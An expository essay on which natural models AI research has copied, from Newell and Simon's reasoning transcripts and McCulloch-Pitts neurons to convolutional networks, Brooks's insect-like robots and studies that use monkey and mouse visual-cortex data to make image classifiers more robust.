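Most AI researchers began with a view of what makes people or animals intelligent and used it to choose what to copy. Newell and Simon thought intelligence was reasoning, so they studied people as they reasoned. Connectionists thought it came from the connections between neurons, so they studied neurons. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought both groups had started with abilities that were too advanced, so he studied insects. Proof checkers are an exception because they don't imitate anything in nature.

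### Copying people who reason

Symbolic researchers modelled the mind on a machine that was itself modelled on a person. Fodor and Pylyshyn trace Classical theories of the mind to the machines of Alan Turing and John von Neumann. Turing arrived at his abstract machine in 1936 by analysing what a clerk does when calculating on paper. The clerk looks at a few symbols, remembers what stage the work has reached, writes or erases something, and moves to another part of the paper.

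Newell and Simon wanted richer evidence, so they gave students logic puzzles and recorded them thinking aloud. In the transcripts, people kept comparing what they had with what they wanted, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. The General Problem Solver worked the same way, using what Newell and Simon called means-ends analysis. Their everyday example was a parent who wants to get a child to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, and a car reduces distance. But the car needs a new battery, so the next goal is to get a garage to fit one, which requires a phone call. To test the program as a theory of human thinking, they compared its record of steps with a student's transcript and looked for differences.

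Neurons had no part in this theory. In Marr's terms, Newell and Simon copied the algorithmic level and treated the implementational level as replaceable hardware, since one program can run on many kinds of computer. People can say which rule of logic they are about to try, but not how they recognise a face or stay upright, so Newell and Simon could not copy those abilities from the transcripts. Simon and Anders Ericsson later argued that people's reports are trustworthy when they say what they are attending to at that moment, and much less so when they explain themselves afterwards. That is a fair defence of the transcripts, but it does not cover the skills people use without attending to them, which were the ones that interested Dreyfus.

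### Neurons as logic gates

In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts started from the nervous system and also arrived at logic. Their idealised neuron is on or off, and it comes on if enough of its excitatory inputs are on and none of its inhibitory inputs is. Such neurons can compute "and" and "or", as the hidden units of the exclusive-or network did, and an inhibitory input lets them compute "not". These three operations are enough to build any finite logical formula.

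Both sides of the debate descend from this idea. Von Neumann used such neurons to describe a computer's switching elements in a 1945 report that influenced most later machines, and symbolic AI modelled the mind on those machines. Connectionists kept the network and made its connections adjustable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes late twentieth-century connectionism as a brain-inspired replacement for a computer-inspired approach. This is right about the rivalry, but the computer's design had also drawn on a theory of neurons.

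Turing belongs to both lines as well. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, describe his 1948 proposal to connect neuron-like elements largely at random and then train the network by "appropriate interference, mimicking education". With enough elements, it could learn any task a Turing machine can carry out. Turing also suggested simulating the network and its training in a computer program, as nearly everyone has done since.

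The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes neural networks as simplified models of the brain, whose weights represent the effects of synapses, the junctions between neurons. The units in these networks are much simpler than real neurons. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to reproduce, millisecond by millisecond, the behaviour of one realistically simulated neuron from the cortex.

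### From visual cortex to convolutional networks

The closest copy of the brain in AI began with experiments on cats in the 1950s and 1960s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single cells in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They found "simple" cells, which fire when a bar of light appears at a particular angle in a particular place, and "complex" cells, which also respond to a particular angle but keep firing if the bar moves a little. They proposed that a complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle at neighbouring positions, and fires if any of them does.

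Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into the neocognitron, a network for recognising handwritten characters that he published in 1980. One layer repeats the same small detectors at every position, like simple cells. The next layer pools the outputs of neighbouring detectors, like complex cells. The two kinds of layer alternate, so later detectors respond to corners, and still later ones to whole characters.

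A row of six pixels can show the effect. Suppose a detector multiplies three neighbouring pixels by −1, 2 and −1, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with 0. The detector fits at four positions in the row, and a pooling unit takes the largest of the four outputs.

| Pixels | Detector outputs | Pooled output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 0 | 2 |
| 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 2 0 | 2 |

The bright pixel has moved, but the pooled output is the same. The design also uses fewer weights, because the shared detector has only three, while four separate units, each with its own six weights, one per pixel, would need 24.

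Fukushima's network learned mainly by strengthening whichever detectors already responded most. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs kept the shared detectors and trained them by back-propagation to read handwritten postcodes. Because the detectors were shared, their network had about 65,000 connections but fewer than 10,000 separate weights. This design is called a convolutional network, and AlexNet was a much larger example.

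Convolutional networks copied the cortex's local detectors and its order of layers. They left out the pulses neurons use to communicate, most of the connections that run back from later areas to earlier ones, and the moment-to-moment variation in a neuron's response. Training still produced similarities that nobody had designed. AlexNet's first layer learned to detect stripes at various angles, much as simple cells do. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained only to recognise objects could be used to predict how cells respond in two later visual areas of monkeys, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

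### Rewards, insects and bodies

Reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaZero, copies the way trainers teach animals. Eponon and colleagues trace it to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained learning by reward and punishment and ignored the learner's mind. They think the method inherited behaviourism's weakness, because the theory has no account of how a learner organises what it knows. That is true of the theory alone, but designers can supply the organisation, as AlphaZero's did by adding search. Eponon and colleagues also trace deep learning to cognitivism, the study of how minds store and organise information. This is less convincing, since symbolic AI developed alongside cognitivism and is more closely related to it.

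In this case, the copy helped biologists. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal the difference between the reward an animal expects and the one it gets, a quantity that reinforcement learning programs were already computing.

Brooks, then at MIT, rejected both the symbolic and the connectionist starting points. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he noted that insects appeared about 450 million years ago, humans about 2.5 million years ago, and writing about 5,000 years ago. He thought sensing and moving must be the hard part because they took so much longer to evolve than reasoning, and that reasoning must be fairly simple once they are in place.

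Rodney Brooks's robots had layers of simple circuits that linked sensors directly to motors, with no central description of the world. In an early robot, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, but the lower one kept running. If the third layer failed, the robot still avoided walls, which is graceful degradation without any distributed representation. The design also avoids the frame problem, because a robot that keeps sensing its surroundings doesn't need to work out which facts its last action left unchanged.

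Bishop (2014) notes that the idea of intelligence as rooted solely in the brain is fairly modern, and that the embodied alternative goes back to the classical era. The main objection to Brooks is that a robot cannot deal with things that are out of sight, such as a meeting next Tuesday, just by reacting to its surroundings. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), the philosopher David Kirsh argued that much of what people do depends on concepts and cannot come from reacting to what is in front of them. Brooks's approach suited the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner of which his company sold millions. Language models, which have no bodies, later learned a good deal of reasoning from text. That counts against Brooks's claim that reasoning has to come last, though he could reply that people with bodies wrote the text.

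### What the genome can hold

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI researchers had paid too much attention to learning. A foal can stand within hours of birth, and a spider hunts without being taught. He concluded that most of what animals know comes from evolution, which wires it into their brains through the genome.

The human genome is much too small to list the brain's wiring. It has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, so at least 10^14 connections. Specifying which of the 10^11 neurons a connection leads to takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. A complete list would need at least 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must contain rules instead, such as one that connects cells of a certain type to nearby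 cells of another type. Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggested that it helps animals generalise, because a short rule has no room for special cases.

In 2024 Zador, Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues tried the idea on artificial networks. They compressed the weights of trained networks by several orders of magnitude and rebuilt the networks from the compressed version. Some of the rebuilt networks performed nearly as well as the fully trained ones before any training of their own. On harder problems they also adapted better to new tasks.

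Zador agrees with Marcus that a learner should start with much built in, but looks for that structure in wiring rules rather than in symbols. The argument is stronger for spiders than for people, who spend years learning. It also does not identify which rules an engineer should copy. Researchers can try to find them by training models on many related problems, as in the meta-learning experiments, or by measuring the brain.

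### A front end modelled on monkeys

Vision offers the best tests of whether copying the brain makes a network more robust, because tiny changes designed to mislead fool image networks but hardly affect people. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) compared 30 image networks with recordings from 102 cells in the primary visual cortex of monkeys. Networks that better predicted the cells' responses tended to stay more accurate under weak attacks of this kind (r = 0.85).

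They then replaced the first layers of several networks with a model of V1 whose weights stayed fixed during training. The model had 512 detectors at each position, half like simple cells and half like complex cells. The researchers drew the detectors' angles and sizes from the ranges and frequencies that biologists had measured. Real neurons respond a little differently each time, so they also added random noise to each detector's output, with more noise for stronger responses. The table compares three versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

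| Version | Unaltered photographs | Under attack | With blur, snow and similar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| V1 front end | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

The front end almost matched adversarial training under attack, lost much less accuracy on unaltered photographs, and needed no costly extra training.

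Dapello and colleagues then removed the parts one at a time. Removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 points, which is most of the gain. No other removal lowered it by more than 4.5 points. Spreading the detectors' angles and sizes evenly, instead of following the monkey measurements, made no real difference under attack. Adding noise to an ordinary network gave less than half of the overall improvement, so the noise must work together with the detectors. The versions with and without noise predicted the monkey cells about equally well, so a closer match to the cortex cannot explain the large difference in robustness between them.

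The attacks were also weak. They changed each pixel by between 1/1020 and 1/255, whereas the usual ImageNet test allows 4/255. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put the same front end on a small network and attacked it at 8/255, the usual strength for CIFAR-10. They also built a front end that wasn't based on biology. It used a standard mathematical method to split the image into waves of different sizes, then added plain random noise. The last column gives each network's lowest score under three kinds of attack.

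| Network | Unaltered photographs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| V1 front end | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| Waves and plain noise | 56.3% | 20.7% |
| Adversarial training, no special front end | 58.1% | 26.2% |

Guessing would score 10%. Su and Kempe used a network of only three layers, so larger ones might do better. At this strength, though, the V1 model gave almost no protection, and less than a formula did.

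The biological details may matter more for ordinary image corruptions. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues for keeping to the measured properties of V1 cells, and the researchers tested their networks on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) puts a simulated retina before V1. Both studies keep Dapello's basic design.

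### Training networks to match recordings

Another approach leaves the network's design alone and uses brain recordings during training. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed mice 5,100 grey photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in V1. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the neurons' responses were, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and added a penalty for each pair that it represented differently from the mice:

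penalty = [arctanh(similarity in the network) − arctanh(similarity in the mice)]²

The arctanh function stretches the two ends of the scale, so the same difference counts for more when the similarities are high. If a pair has a similarity of 0.2 in the network and 0.6 in the mice, the penalty is (0.203 − 0.693)² = 0.24.

Under the heaviest random noise, the network trained this way got about 50% right, compared with about 20% for an ordinary one. The gain against changes designed to fool the network was much smaller. The table shows the typical size of the smallest change per pixel that fooled each network, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

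| Training | Smallest change that fools the network |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0025 |
| With scrambled mouse similarities | 0.0030 |
| With mouse similarities | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial | 0.029 |

Scrambled similarities, which carry no information about which pictures look alike to a mouse, still produced more than half of the gain. Adversarial training gave more than eight times the protection of Li and colleagues' method, though they point out that it protects mainly against the type of change it trains on, while theirs did not target any particular type. Raw recordings were too noisy to help as much, so Li and colleagues used the predictions of a model fitted to the recordings.

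Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, then showed that the mouse data were unnecessary. The mouse similarities correlated strongly (r = 0.83) with the similarities between the photographs' pixels. Attias and colleagues replaced the mouse similarities with a rule that treats two photographs as alike if their pixel similarity is above 0.8, as opposites if it is below −0.8, and as unrelated otherwise. The resulting networks were about as robust as the ones trained on mouse data, and they failed against the same attack, which changes an image step by step and keeps the changes that lower the network's confidence.

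Copying later visual areas may help AI more than copying V1, because cells in those later areas respond to whole objects. *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2022) used recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. With data from 188 neurons, a network became 20.9 points more accurate under attack and 11.1 points more accurate on photographs from a different collection, according to the review *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024). But the attacks changed pixels by only 0.001 or 0.002, compared with about 0.016 in the usual test.

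Mineault and colleagues noticed that most such studies compare their networks only with undefended ones. They made the fairer comparison in a simulation, using a robust network in place of the brain. With the smallest training set, a student network that learned only from labels got 45% right under attack. One that also matched the robust network's internal similarities got 62%, and one with adversarial training got 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one point. When they added noise to the robust network's activity, to mimic real brain recordings, the benefit shrank and finally disappeared.

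### Blur as an explanation

Changes designed to fool a network are often in an image's fine detail, so brain data might help only by teaching the network to ignore fine detail, as training on blurred pictures would. This seems largely right for V1. Attias and colleagues found that their rule, which did as well as the mouse data, protected mainly against fine-grained changes.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation on networks trained to match seven areas of the human visual system. Networks matched to later areas were more robust, and networks matched to scrambled data did not gain as much. The more robust networks also relied more on coarse patterns and on a band of medium detail that people need to recognise objects. The team then trained other networks to rely on these bands by scrambling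 the rest of the picture. Relying on medium detail did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Relying on coarse patterns improved it modestly, even though this training changed which bands the networks relied on far more than brain data had.

Blur explains only a small part of what the later areas contribute, and nobody has yet identified the rest. None of the four comparison networks in this part of the study had adversarial training, so the results do not show whether using brain data can work as well.

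Pitkow (2026), a co-author of the mouse study, describes the gains so far as modest and asks when to expect more. *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* uses a simplified mathematical model to derive an exchange rate between brain recordings and ordinary labelled examples. The rate depends on how closely the recorded activity relates to the task, how noisy both kinds of data are, and how many recordings there already are. In this model, gains in robustness can be large when test conditions differ from training conditions and the recordings teach a network which differences to ignore.

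### Robust networks that disagree with people

If brain-like networks tend to be more robust, robust networks might also process images more as people do, but the evidence is mixed. Dapello and colleagues found in 2020 that adversarially trained networks predicted the responses of V1 cells better than any conventionally trained network. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports that adversarial training made nine networks less similar to monkeys' V4 and IT, and also less similar to ordinary networks.

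Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared robust image classifiers with people in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, with one choosing the label "lion", for instance, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures in total. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other people predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

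The average across all four classifiers had to be 50%, because when two classifiers disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one is right. The individual figures near 50% therefore show only that no classifier was noticeably closer to people than the rest. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. That gap is real, although the researchers had selected odd pictures to divide similar classifiers.

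### Back-propagation and transformers

Neural networks copied the brain's layout, but not necessarily how it learns. Back-propagation sends errors backwards through the same weights that carried the activations forwards. A neuron sends its pulses one way, and biologists know of no mechanism that sends back the strength of its synapses on other cells. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that small networks could still learn when errors were sent back through fixed random weights, because the forward weights gradually aligned with the backward ones. Two years later, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this method and others like it did far worse than back-propagation on ImageNet. The brain may do something equivalent to back-propagation, but researchers don't agree on what.

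Neuroscience had little influence on the design of the transformer. Its attention mechanism came from work on machine translation, and engineers adopted it because it worked and ran quickly on graphics chips. In 2022 James Whittington and colleagues pointed out a mathematical similarity between transformers and a model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, but nobody had used that similarity to design transformers.

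Transformers also weaken the case for copying the cortex in vision. In 2020 researchers at Google cut images into patches and gave them to a transformer, which had to learn from the data that an object looks the same wherever it appears. It did a few points worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, but better after training on 300 million. The bias that convolutional networks borrow from the cortex was most useful when data were scarce, as one would expect from Sutton's essay.

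### What a match with the brain proves

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, put the usual inference from networks to brains into logical form:

1. If a network correlates with people's behaviour or brain activity, it does what people do.
2. The network does correlate.
3. Therefore, it does what people do.

The first line of the argument is that a network that correlates with people does what people do. Adversarial images show that networks do not classify as people do, yet the same networks correlate well with brain data, so the first line is false. Guest and Martin complain that researchers do not draw this conclusion and usually say instead that the network needs different training or another feature of the brain.

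It is more plausible that a network that worked like the brain would correlate with it, but it is a fallacy to infer from the correlation that a network works like the brain. A quartz watch and a clockwork watch show the same time, though only the clockwork one has a mainspring.

In a later article, *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, Guest and Martin (2025) link this habit to a change of aims. Before about 2010, connectionists mostly built networks to find out what their theories implied, and McClelland warned that a good fit to the data never shows a model to be the true explanation. Since then, many researchers have aimed to predict as much of the data as possible, and some equate this with understanding. Guest and Martin also worry about the influence of companies that fund research and keep their models' code and training data secret.

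A neuroscientist could answer that the inference was never meant as a proof, and that a correlation is still evidence. Its strength depends on how often networks that work differently from the brain would show the same correlation. Suppose a brain-like network would match the recordings 90% of the time, and a network that works differently would match them 80% of the time. If a network had a 20% chance of being brain-like before the test, a match would raise that chance to only 22%. The real situation may be similar. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that ordinary and robustly trained networks predicted brain responses about equally well, but tiny designed changes to the images disturbed the ordinary networks' predictions far more. Researchers learn more by testing whether a model fails where the brain fails than by measuring its fit on ordinary pictures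 again.

### Neuroscience for AI safety

Mineault, Zador and colleagues want to copy from the brain to make AI safer. They note that people cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore without much harm and cooperate. Because people also start wars, the researchers recommend copying selected abilities rather than whole minds. Their eight proposals include models that predict how sensory neurons respond ("digital twins"), simulations of whole brains and bodies, training AI on brain data, working out what rewards the brain learns from, and using neuroscientists' methods to inspect AI systems. They sort the proposals by Marr's levels of analysis and by what each would improve, such as robustness or people's ability to check what a system is doing.

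The digital twins are the most practical. A model already trained on about 66,000 neurons in other mice needed 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse to do as well as a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. They see only a narrow direct path from brain data to more robust networks, and they ask for recordings of how neurons respond to adversarial images and for comparisons with the best existing defences.

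Later research has filled in some of this programme. Shao and colleagues tested one explanation of the gains, and Pitkow worked out when the data would be worth collecting. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) extends the idea to 12 models that handle both pictures and text. It links a closer match with early visual cortex to greater resistance when users try to talk a model out of a correct answer. The sample is small, and the models differ in many ways besides their resemblance to the cortex.

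One argument for simulating a whole brain is that a simulated person would be easier to understand than an alien machine, though Mineault and colleagues reply that this might not hold for a simulation running much faster than a human. Such a simulation is still a long way off. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.
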